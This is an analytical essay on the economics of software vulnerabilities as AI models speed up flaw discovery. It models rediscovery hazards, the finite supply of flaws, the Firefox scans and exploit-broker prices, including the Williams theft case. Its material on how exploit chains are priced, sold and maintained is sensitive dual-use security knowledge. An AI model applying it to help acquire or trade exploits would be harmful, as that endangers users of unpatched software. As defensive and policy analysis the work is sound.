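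There is very little evidence on that last kind of overlap. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, the leak included five serious flaws. Somebody else had already used one of them in attacks, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues mention the resulting rate of 20 per cent but advise scepticism, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked. Bilge and Dumitras found another case in their data. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, used a Windows flaw that a second piece of malware had been exploiting for more than two years before the flaw became public. One set of attackers may have obtained it from the other rather than finding it separately.

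### The constant-hazard model

Annual rates are easier to compare with the help of a simple model. Suppose that in every short period, a secret flaw runs the same risk of rediscovery, regardless of how long it has already lasted. Statisticians call this risk per unit of time the hazard. If the hazard is h per year, then

chance that the flaw is still undiscovered by others after t years = e^(−ht)

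and the average wait is 1/h years. An annual rediscovery rate r corresponds to a hazard of −ln(1 − r), which is slightly larger than r because the flaws found early in a year are no longer there to be found later.

| Annual rate | Hazard per year | Found by others within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Busby's collection) | 0.059 | 16% | 44% |
| 12.7% (all four programs) | 0.136 | 33% | 74% |
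| 20% (top of the withdrawn range) | 0.223 | 49% | 89% |

A difference that looks modest over one year becomes large over the years an owner might hope to keep a flaw secret. Someone with 100 secret flaws would lose 16 of them in three years at the lowest rate and 49 at the highest.

Exploit chains are more fragile than single flaws because losing any link can break them. If a chain uses three flaws and each has a 5.7 per cent chance of rediscovery in a year, the chance that others find at least one is 16 per cent. At 20 per cent per flaw, it is 49 per cent. Keeping spare parts, as XBOW did for its Chrome chain, is one way to reduce this risk.

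The same model applies to the end of secrecy. An average secret lifetime of 6.9 years implies a hazard of 1/6.9, or about 0.145 a year. At that hazard, a quarter of a collection should be public after 2.0 years, half after 4.8 and three quarters after 9.6. Ablon observed 1.5 years for a quarter and 9.5 for three quarters. The model fits the long-lived flaws well, but the first flaws became public sooner than it predicts.

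One would expect early losses like these if some flaws were much easier to find than others. If half the flaws in a collection had a 40 per cent chance of rediscovery each year and the other half only 2 per cent, others would find 21 per cent of the collection in the first year. Most of the remaining flaws would be hard to find, so the rate would fall to 16 per cent in the second year and keep falling. In such a collection, the longer a flaw has stayed secret, the more likely it is to be hard to find, so an owner can reasonably expect an old secret to be less likely than a new one to be found in the coming year.

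This inference holds only as long as searchers keep using similar methods. For example, human reviewers and testing tools had missed a flaw in OpenBSD for 27 years before Mythos Preview, a new kind of searcher, found it. The old severe flaws that Lbath and colleagues counted had similar histories. An owner who estimated the risk from past survival would have been too confident about all of them.

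### How secrecy ends without rediscovery

A hazard of 0.145 means that 13.5 per cent of Busby's secret flaws should become public each year, more than twice the 5.7 per cent that Ablon gives as the annual collision rate. Both estimates come from the same collection, but Ablon's is a median, so an occasional year in which many flaws become public hardly affects it. Ablon's figure also includes flaws that Busby found late in the year, which had little time to become public, and older ones that had already proved hard to find.

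A secret can end without anyone rediscovering the flaw. The owner may disclose it, as Busby sometimes did, or a victim may catch the exploit in use. The exploit may also leak, as the National Security Agency's tools did. The WannaCry worm later used one of the flaws those tools exploited. A programmer may also remove the flaw by accident while rewriting the code. Ablon calls such flaws zombies because they can still be exploited in old versions.

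Rediscovery does not always end a flaw's secrecy. If a second attacker finds Larkspur's flaw and keeps quiet, two groups can now break into users' phones. The danger has grown, but the flaw's secret lifetime continues because nothing has become public. Some flaws never become public, or remain usable even after they do. About one in six of Busby's still-secret flaws were what Ablon calls immortal, meaning that they were in products nobody maintained any longer and would never be patched.

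A long average secret lifetime shows that people who find and report flaws seldom find the ones in the collection, but it does not prove that rediscovery is rare overall. Ablon offers two possible explanations for the long lifetimes. Flaws may be so numerous that searchers seldom find the same one, or each flaw may be hard to find. AI should affect these lifetimes less if flaws are numerous, at least until searchers have found a large share of them, and more if each is hard to find.

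### Do AI systems find the same flaws?

Lbath and colleagues still cite 5.7 per cent as an estimate of the annual rediscovery rate, although its data end in 2016. A first reason to think the rate is higher today is that more people are searching. From January to October 2026, the public catalogue credited 10,326 different finders, against 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 per cent of the credits went to people or organisations it had never credited before. If searchers work independently, their hazards add up, so ten times as much searching would raise the hazard from 0.059 to 0.59 and the annual rate from 5.7 to 44 per cent.

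These searchers may also look in the same places. In 2005, Ozment listed several causes of rediscovery, putting the use of similar tools first. The others were a small amount of security-critical code, a newly recognised type of flaw and a newly fashionable target. In three months of 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in the libraries that display images. Language models strengthen the effect of similar tools, because thousands of people can now use the same few models to search the same public source code. They may also strengthen the effect of fashionable targets, because anyone who reads about a flaw in one part of a program can have a model search the neighbouring parts the same day.

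Running the same model does not guarantee the same result, however. Suppose a flaw turns up in one run in a thousand. Someone who runs the model ten times has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and someone who runs it a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance. Two casual users may therefore find different flaws, while two well-funded campaigns with the same model will overlap heavily. A flaw that the model never finds stays hidden from all its users.

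Maintainers do receive duplicate reports. Stenberg told a meeting in October 2026 that curl gets them because more than one person runs the same tools. This is first-hand testimony about the cause, but duplicates are especially likely at curl because people search it as intensively as any project, and those who report flaws all want credit from the same famous project. Fewer people are searching the neglected business program that a criminal might want to break into.

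Individual cases also show that serious flaws, not just shallow ones, can have several finders. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the embargo had ended. Google already knew about one of the three flaws in XBOW's original Chrome chain. We cannot use such cases to estimate how often flaws are found again, because collisions get more attention than flaws with only one finder.

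The strongest claim that AI finders differ comes from AISLE, which sells AI code analysis and profits from the difference. Vlcek, writing for AISLE in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, agrees that people who give the same public model a generic prompt are "all drawing from one shared brain", and concludes that a flaw found this way is exclusive for practically no time. But he says that different analysis systems, run on the same code, produce findings that barely overlap. A customer that compared several vendors with its own system told AISLE that each had found flaws the others missed.

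Vlcek gives no figures for this overlap, but his company, AISLE, advertises that it found six flaws in curl after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE also says that curl's maintainers patched all six. If this account is right, two of the best-equipped searchers missed six real flaws, and other users of their models would probably have missed them too.

The example is weaker evidence about overlap in general. By September 2026, people had been running the popular models on curl for months, and its maintainers had been fixing the flaws they reported. The remaining flaws were almost necessarily ones that those models had trouble finding. A new system searching that code will find different flaws, even if it would have found most of the same ones in code the other models hadn't searched. AISLE also chose which result to advertise, and it had little reason to advertise a search that only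 repeated OpenAI's findings.

A fair test of how often AI systems find the same flaws would give two systems the same budget and the same version of a program that nobody had yet searched with AI. The testers would group the findings by the underlying coding mistake and count the mistakes that both systems found. If one system found 40 flaws and the other 50, with 10 in common, the second would have rediscovered a quarter of the first one's findings. Repeating the test with two runs of the same model would show how much of the difference comes from chance. The budget would have to be realistic, because a low one makes overlap look rare.

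Public records allow a rougher estimate. The catalogue gained 2.3 times as many records in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. If Ablon's annual rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent still held in 2025, and secret flaws shared fully in this increase, the rate would have risen to about 12 per cent. If secret flaws instead followed the old, severe ones, which people reported 6 to 11 times as often, it would have reached 30 to 48 per cent. Higher rates would reduce the value of an exclusive exploit and make long embargoes and government stockpiles riskier.

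These estimates of scale could be wrong in either direction. Part of the growth in records may have causes other than better searching, and the flaws that skilled groups keep may be ones that current models cannot find. On the other hand, the records leave out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. Much of the growth comes from vendors searching their own code. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, against 1.6 times for those from third parties such as bounty programmes. The vendor is the worst second finder for the owner of a secret flaw, because a fix usually follows.

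The evidence suggests that how long a flaw stays secret depends on how hard it was to find. Anyone who finds a flaw with a public model and a modest budget should assume that others have it or soon will. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux's maintainers already ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as if it were public. A flaw that took unusual expertise, a private system or a very large search is more likely to stay secret, but only until a better model becomes public and all its users gain the same ability at once.

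## Whether the supply of flaws can run out

How much a fix helps depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw in a program. If the program has five flaws, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one, and fixing one flaw lowers that to 34 per cent. If it has 100 flaws, the attacker is almost certain to find one, and a single fix makes no measurable difference. The supply is sparse in the first case, where each fix noticeably reduces what attackers can find, and dense in the second. Defenders can turn a dense supply into a sparse one, but only by fixing nearly everything. If they fixed half of the 100 flaws, the attacker's chance of finding one would still be above 99 per cent.

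In 2014 the security analyst Dan Geer based a policy proposal on the distinction between sparse and dense flaws. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech at the Black Hat conference, he proposed that the US government buy flaws at many times the market price and publish them. If flaws are sparse, these purchases would empty rivals' stockpiles, and the government's spending would eventually fall. If they are dense, the high prices would attract more searchers, who would find more flaws, and the government would keep paying for little benefit. Cheap discovery makes the distinction matter more, because people who can find flaws for a few hundred dollars each could sell them to such a buyer in bulk.

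### Evidence from before AI

Rescorla's doubt that finding holes pays, published in 2005, starts with a finder who is deciding whether to report a flaw. Reporting it leads to a fix, but also tells attackers about the flaw, and they break into machines that nobody has updated. These break-ins are the public cost. If the finder stays silent, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case users pay the public cost later, plus the private cost of attacks made while the flaw was still secret. According to *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

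p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

where p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. If p is 50 per cent, the private cost has to be larger than the public cost. If p is 10 per cent, it has to be more than nine times as large.

Rescorla linked p, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw, to the size of the supply. If people find flaws in random order, p cannot exceed the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. When the supply is large, that share is tiny, so keeping a flaw secret does less harm than publishing it. To see whether real software has such a large supply, he dated 1,391 flaws by the release of the first version they affected and checked whether people found fewer as the software aged. He also examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 separately, and the rate of discovery did not clearly fall in any of them.

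The interpretation most favourable to disclosure was that half of a program's flaws are found in roughly two and a half to three and a half years. Even then, Rescorla pointed out, people would rather suffer harm later than now. If they discount future harm by 3 per cent a year, reporting is worthwhile only when a flaw that attackers find first does at least 12 per cent more damage than one a researcher reports.

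The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that flaws are found in random order. In a mailing-list discussion of *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that others would tend to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that the question needed more study, and the duplicate reports that Ozment later counted at Microsoft gave Simon some support. AI affects both sides of the inequality. More searching raises p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, which favours reporting. But AI also helps attackers turn a published flaw into an attack quickly, which Rescorla noted increases the harm from disclosure.

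Rescorla's records were also unreliable about when a flaw had entered the code. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), solved this problem for OpenBSD by tracing each flaw through the project's full history of changes. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first, so finding no improvement there would have been a bad sign for other software. Of the flaws already present in May 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the report dates estimated that people had found about two-thirds of these old flaws by the end.

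The decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. In a follow-up, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added 1,630 flaws in Firefox, and found that both programs had become more secure with age.

A falling number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they could not adjust for searchers' effort or skill, and Rescorla had the same problem. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes become rarer as flaws run out, using 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and smaller samples for two web servers. For Mozilla, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. This would happen if labour determined the count, but a year with many flaws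 could equally have drawn in more people.

Which flaws can be found depends heavily on who or what is searching. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that dates from about the time Ozment and Schechter's study began. Their estimate that two-thirds of the old flaws had been found therefore applies, at best, to flaws that people could find with the methods of the time.

### Estimating the total from two searches

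Two independent searches of the same code allow an estimate of the total that does not depend on trends over time. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one search finds A flaws and the other finds B, then

total ≈ A × B / overlap

Suppose one search of a program finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first search found half of the second one's flaws. If those 80 are a fair sample of all the flaws in the program, the first search also found about half of the total, which must be about 200. Together the searches found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain. The estimate becomes unstable when the overlap is small, since four shared flaws would give a total of 2,000 and two would give 4,000.

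Correlated searches make the estimate too low. A program might have 200 flaws that are easy to find and 800 that are hard. If two searches each have a 50 per cent chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1 per cent chance of finding any given hard one, each will find about 108 flaws, and about 50 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 233, less than a quarter of the true 1,000, because the hard flaws rarely appear on either list. Two runs of the same model are likely to produce this error because they tend to miss the same flaws, so their estimate is roughly the number of flaws that model can find.

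Specialised searches cause the opposite error. If one search looks only at networking code and the other only at graphics, they will find no flaws in common, however few there are. Vlcek claims that the findings of different AI analysis systems barely overlap. This could mean that the supply is enormous, or just that each system is good at finding different kinds of flaws.

### Successive models on Firefox

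Firefox is the best-documented case of successive models searching the same code. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity and fixed all 22 in Firefox 148. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), its security team then found dozens more. Mozilla's post *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. The post adds that a single flaw of this kind in a target as well defended as Firefox would have been a red alert in 2025.

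The second search of Firefox found 271 flaws, more than twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found in the first. Pesoli and colleagues report that 180 of the 271 (66 per cent) were high severity, compared with 64 per cent of the first 22. If Opus 4.6 had found most of the serious flaws in Firefox, the second search should have found fewer of them. The two releases were close together, so most of the 271 were probably already in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it.

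A better model explains part of the increase, since Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests. But Mozilla also put in more effort. Its team had been working around the clock since February, and for Firefox 150 it ran the model inside a system built on its existing testing tools. That system generated test cases, ran many searches in parallel and removed duplicates. The security team found more flaws after the first batch, which suggests that more work and expertise would have raised the count even without Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, so about 150 came from other sources if that total includes all 271.

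The model and the effort both changed between Firefox 148 and 150, so the counts for those releases cannot show whether the supply of flaws is running out. To separate the effects of these two changes, someone could run Opus 4.6 on the old code with Mozilla's later system and budget, and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds. Testing for a shrinking supply would instead require the same model to search a later release with the same budget. If it found far fewer old flaws, Mozilla would have nearly used up what that model can find.

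### Do defenders win in the long run?

Mozilla and Anthropic both expect AI to make software much safer eventually. Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from the flaws that machines missed, because they could spend months of expert labour finding one, while defenders had to look for them all. Once machines can find the same flaws as experts, it becomes practical for defenders to look everywhere. For defenders to win, the supply of flaws has to be finite, fixes have to outpace new flaws, defenders have to search before attackers do, and users have to install the fixes.

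A program of finite length has a finite number of flaws, but that doesn't show there are few enough for defenders to work through. Mozilla thinks there are, because it has seen no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found. It therefore does not expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds. But a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many examples of each. Vlcek agrees that the number is finite, but says the industry is nowhere near saturation and that each better model exposes flaws that were out of reach before.

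In Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that severity for 62.4 per cent of the sample they checked. If that rate holds for the rest, the scan found almost 3,900 severe flaws, or fewer than four per project. This estimate covers only what one model found, but if there were no other flaws, fixing those four would make a project much safer.

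Public records do not yet show the supply shrinking. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new records in the public catalogue in January 2026 and 16,949 in October, and they see no sign of exhaustion in code whose age they could establish. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once people have searched all the existing code. The rising count does not rule this out, because searching has also increased. Among records that name a finder, the number of finders grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the number of records grew 2.1-fold. Finds per person therefore fell, which may reflect either a shrinking supply or the many newcomers.

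The second premise fails if programmers add flaws as quickly as others remove them. Suppose a program gains n flaws a year and its maintainers find and fix a share f of the existing ones each year. The number of flaws then settles at n/f. With 100 new flaws a year, it settles at 500 if maintainers fix 20 per cent a year and at 125 if they fix 80 per cent. Better discovery lowers this number but never brings it to zero. If AI-assisted programming tripled the number of new flaws, the total would settle at 375 even if maintainers fixed 80 per cent a year.

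New code could keep adding to the supply of flaws. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. In Ozment and Schechter's data, the code added in one OpenBSD release had nearly four times as many reported flaws per line as the older code, although that release introduced encryption software, which flaw hunters examine closely. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs might then grow faster than the ability to find them.

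Developers can also use AI to check code before they release it, which reduces the number of flaws in released software. Anthropic bases its long-run optimism on this. Safer programming languages reduce the number of flaws too. Lbath and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's flaws in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025 as Google adopted languages that prevent them. Old code is harder to improve this way. Mozilla says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ in Rust, one of the safer languages, and that Rust prevents only some classes of flaw.

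Incomplete patches weaken the second premise slightly further. In an earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the whole flaw. That failure rate would raise the settled number in the example above only from 125 to about 134. But for an individual flaw, a failed fix can be worse than none, because attackers can learn from it where to look while users believe they are safe.

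Defenders searched first in 2026, at least in the most important software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, and within a month most had each found hundreds of severe flaws in their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 severe ones. But the head start was short, because four months after the partners gained access, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 14 per cent.

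A few months may be enough for a company like Cloudflare, but most software has no team ready to search it. Finding flaws first also helps only if someone then fixes them, and most of those reported in bulk to outside maintainers remain unfixed. Attackers don't need to be as thorough. In the example of the program with 100 flaws, defenders who found and fixed 95 of them would still leave an attacker with a 41 per cent chance of getting in.

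Defenders have the least control over the last premise. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of large organisations in which a patch could take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines that needed it. Some devices never get an update, because their makers have stopped supporting them or their owners don't know that one exists. For the owners of these devices, reporting a flaw cannot be worthwhile under Rescorla's inequality, because they are exposed to the attacks that follow publication and get no protection from the fix. Faster discovery therefore makes them less safe.

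Firefox comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because one organisation can search the code, repair it and send users the fix automatically. An internet router whose maker has gone out of business meets only the first condition.

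## What exploit buyers pay for

Geer's plan to buy up flaws would have made the US government compete with buyers who want more than a flaw. An intelligence agency following a group of people wants to read their phones for months without anyone noticing. For that, it needs a flaw, a reliable exploit, and someone to repair the exploit when an update breaks it. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog likewise says that demand centres on a period of covert access, and that brokers refine researchers' bugs into finished exploit chains.

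### Access, reliability and exclusivity

Some buyers pay for access to a single device. In 2016 the FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth Security $900,000 to unlock one iPhone, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned collection of about 150 prices from court records, leaks and the press. Spyware makers sell the same access to many customers and charge by the number of phones. In a leaked 2016 price list, the Israeli company NSO Group charges $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 a phone. A hundred more cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. Once an exploit chain exists, using it on another phone costs little, though each use adds to the chance that someone detects the attack.

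Buyers pay more for an exploit that is sure to work on their target machines. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller published an account of selling a Linux exploit to a US agency. The agency offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and Miller settled for $50,000 without the condition, so the assurance was worth $30,000.

Exclusivity can matter even more, because each additional user increases the risk that the exploit will be detected. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet's firewalls, and twice that to sell it to only one buyer. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a detected exploit is worse than worthless, because it can reveal who the attackers are and help defenders recognise their other tools.

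### Selling a secret

The researcher who sold the Larkspur exploit in 2023 could not show the broker the flaw without giving it away, but the broker had little reason to pay for something unseen. Waiting was also risky because someone else could find the flaw first. In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), d'Antoine, a member of the offensive industry who heads the security firm Margin Research, adds that customers seldom specify what they want, so a researcher can spend months on an excellent exploit that nobody needs.

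Brokers make such sales easier. A broker that wants repeat business has a reason to pay what it promised, and a researcher who hopes to sell again has a reason to deliver working code. Brokers also know what each customer wants and can combine parts of an exploit from several researchers. Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, offers to price partial chains in proportion to complete ones, according to Security Affairs. Brokers say they charge a commission of about 15 to 17 per cent.

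Buyers can protect themselves further by paying in stages. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker whose files leaked in 2015, bought an exploit for the browser plug-in Flash for $45,000, with half paid at first and the rest due in two monthly instalments. If later payments depend on the exploit still working, the buyer loses less when a patch arrives early, and the seller has a reason to maintain the exploit. Instalments don't prove exclusivity, and a buyer who pays for it has no reliable way to check that the seller has kept the promise. Hacking Team had not asked for exclusivity in the Flash deal, so the developer was free to sell the exploit again.

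### What a shorter life does to the value

The most a buyer should pay depends on how long the access is likely to last. Suppose that access is worth u per year to the buyer, who discounts future benefits at a rate of r per year. Suppose also that a constant hazard h, like the one in the rediscovery model, covers every event that could end the access. The chance that the access still works after t years is e^(−ht), and a benefit received then is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same benefit today. Adding up the benefits over all future dates gives the value V:

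V = ∫ u e^(−rt) e^(−ht) dt = u / (r + h)

The table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent a year (r = 0.10). Its last column divides V by the average life in months.

| Average life | Hazard per year | Value of the exploit | Value per month of expected access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.145 | 4.1u | 0.049u |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.7u | 0.069u |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.9u | 0.076u |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 0.2u | 0.081u |

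The 6.9 years in the top row is the average time exploits stayed secret in Ablon's data. With that lifetime, an exploit giving access worth $1 million a year would justify a price of about $4.1 million. If the average lifetime fell to one year, the exploit would lose 78 per cent of its value and be worth about $900,000.

How long a flaw stays secret is only a rough guide to h, because access can outlast publication on unpatched devices, or end long before it if a victim notices the attack. The hazards of the links in a chain add up, so three flaws at 0.145 each give a total of 0.435 and a value of only 1.9u. Buyers have good reason to pay for support after the sale, because a seller who quickly replaces a broken link reduces the time without access.

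When the average life of an exploit falls from 6.9 years to one, the exploit is worth less in total, but each month of access is worth about 50% more. This is because a buyer of a long-lived exploit pays now for benefits that are years away, and so discounts them heavily.

Buyers would also need more exploits. An agency that wanted continuous access would need a replacement about once a year instead of once every seven years. If sellers could not produce seven times as many, agencies would bid against each other and the price per month would rise further. This has a limit, because u would have to rise about 4.5 times before a one-year exploit was worth as much as the old long-lived one, and agencies have budgets. The US National Security Agency's leaked 2013 budget included $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities.

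V is the ceiling on the price, and the seller's cost is the floor. Competition among sellers pushes the price towards the floor. This may already be happening with exploits for firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks. According to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, Crowdfense offers at most $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, although attackers have used a single exploit of this kind against hundreds of victims. TrendAI, a security company that runs the Zero Day Initiative, calls these exploits underpriced. But they may be easier to produce than phone exploit chains, in which case a buyer can pay far less than the access is worth.

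### Advertised prices

Most well-known exploit prices are offers, which state the most a broker might pay for an exploit that meets all its conditions. The broker pays nothing until somebody delivers one. The phone chains in this table are complete, and "no click" means the victim does not have to do anything.

| Date of list or offer | Broker | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zerodium | Android, no click | $2.5 million |
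| 2019 | Crowdfense | Android or iPhone | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Android or iPhone | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone, by text message, no click | $9 million |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram | $4 million |
| Seen in April 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone, no click | $7 million |
| Seen in April 2026 | Crowdfense | Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |

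SecurityWeek reported in *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* that Crowdfense's top offer had tripled in five years. The Crowdfense price list that TrendAI consulted in April 2026 still had the 2024 prices for iPhone, Android, Chrome and Safari exploits. Crowdfense had therefore not changed its main offers for about two years, while AI models became much better at finding flaws.

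That could mean that AI had not yet affected the price of the best chains, or that Crowdfense had not updated its website. In 2023, Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs the Russian broker Operation Zero, told SecurityWeek that his rivals Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably offering more than their public lists showed. Zerodium, the first broker to publish a full price list, is no longer available for comparison because it appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

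Sellers usually receive less than the advertised maximum. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* puts payments at 30 to 70 per cent of that maximum, so a $7 million offer would pay $2.1 million to $4.9 million. Asking prices come down as well. Hacking Team paid $95,000 for an exclusive Windows exploit after a broker had asked for $150,000.

### The Williams case

Court records give firmer figures for Peter Williams's sales to Operation Zero. Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies. The US defence contractor L3Harris formed Trenchant from Azimuth and another Australian firm. From 2022 to 2025, Williams stole eight of Trenchant's tools and sold them under a false name.

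A former general manager for a US defense contractor had contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced on 24 February 2026. The US Treasury and State Department announced sanctions against Zelenyuk and the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero the same day. The Treasury also counted at least eight tools, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

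Williams's contracts with Operation Zero covered both the code and its upkeep. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), in the newsletter Zero Day, describes them from court papers. Williams signed the first in April 2022, for about $240,000. Operation Zero generally agreed to pay a first sum once it had confirmed that the code worked, and further sums if it kept working. In one case Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A December 2023 contract promised him $2 million for a single tool.

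In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, in one payment of $300,000 and two of $100,000. The FBI confronted him in August, before the last payment was due. His arrest explains part of the gap between $4 million and $1.3 million. Some payments also depended on the tools still working, which may explain more of it. He may also have received more than $1.3 million, because the court papers give that figure as a minimum and describe it as upfront payments.

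Williams received an average of about $162,000 per tool, and his contracts averaged about $500,000 per tool. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* compares the $162,000 average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and calls the 124-fold gap the most important fact in exploit pricing. The comparison is unsound because the $20 million offer was for a complete chain that takes over a phone, whereas the Department of Justice's release on the sentencing describes the stolen goods as exploit components. According to the court papers, the $2 million price of the most expensive tool was consistent with what Operation Zero had advertised.

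The price of stolen tools is a poor guide to what exploits ordinarily sell for. Williams had no development costs to recover, so he could profit at almost any price. He had hidden his identity, so he could hardly sue a buyer that failed to pay. Trenchant and its customers still had the tools, so the sale was not exclusive, and an investigation of the theft could have led to the flaws being fixed. His lawyer told the court that he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm, according to Zero Day. If so, he may have held back the most valuable ones. But nobody has established that Operation Zero knew the tools were stolen. If it did not know, it had no reason to demand a discount for stolen goods, though it may still have paid less to an anonymous newcomer than to a seller with a reputation.

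Trenchant's losses were much larger than Williams's gains. Williams estimated that two of the tools were worth about $35 million, and prosecutors asked the court to make him repay that amount. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed. The tools were worth more to Trenchant because it could sell each one to several governments and maintain it for years. Operation Zero was buying code that might soon stop working, and it still had to find customers.

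US officials allege that Operation Zero resold stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports. Williams had recognised code he had sold being used by a South Korean broker, and he kept selling. Each resale made a tool less valuable to the next buyer, because more people could now expose it.

### Will prices fall or rise?

Even an honest seller cannot guarantee exclusivity, because AI models may find the same flaw. D'Antoine uses the term "half-day" for an exploit that is technically a zero-day but targets software that AI models search so heavily that a buyer has to assume the flaw will not stay secret for long. She expects the risk to be greatest for the most popular targets, because many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and train models on the software they know best.

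A half-day buyer worries about more than a patch. A rival may already have the same exploit, or the buyer may own several like it. If the researcher found the flaw with a model run by another company, that company might know about it too. Some customers may stop buying because they think their own models can produce all the exploits they need.

These arguments point towards lower prices. Higher hazards reduce V, and a larger supply moves the price closer to the seller's cost. The price could fall a long way. The model charges for XBOW's Chrome chain were roughly $40,000, while Crowdfense was advertising up to $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain. Labour and the work of making a demonstration reliable add to the seller's cost, but the remaining margin should still attract more sellers.

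D'Antoine expects volatility and does not predict a general fall. She thinks the market will swing quickly between too many half-days and too few, and that it would be foolish to treat half-days as worthless. She also expects vulnerability researchers' skills to become more important, though as the head of a research firm she has an interest in that forecast.

Vlcek expects the highest exploit prices to keep rising. He argues that as AI makes easily found flaws worthless, buyers pay more for the few that only one party can find, and that better models keep finding more of these. He cites a rise in the highest price from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and to between $7 million and $9 million "today". His company, AISLE, gains if customers believe that hard-to-find flaws are becoming more valuable.

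The price series is weak evidence for this forecast. Vlcek treats advertised maximums as the prices brokers pay, and the figures match lists from two different brokers. His latest figure also matches Crowdfense's 2024 offers, which came before models could build serious exploits cheaply. At least Crowdfense's own offers did rise up to 2024, but phones were becoming harder to attack during those years, which would have made exploit chains more expensive regardless of how cheap it was to find ordinary flaws.

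Better models also complicate Vlcek's forecast, because a rare flaw may stay exclusive only until the next model is released. The buyer of a $7 million chain then runs a greater risk of losing its use early, so the chain is worth less unless access has become more valuable. The forecast therefore holds only if scarcity grows fast enough to outweigh the shorter life. This is possible for phone chains, where few teams can do the work and governments have urgent uses for access. It is less likely for website software or ordinary Windows flaws, so prices could fall in most of the market and still rise for the most expensive exploits.

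The price per month of working access would be more informative than the total price alone, which can fall just because an exploit expires sooner.

| What changes | Price of an exploit | Price per month of access |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits expire sooner | Falls | Rises slightly |
| More sellers can supply them | Falls | Falls |
| The best chains become scarcer | Rises | Rises |

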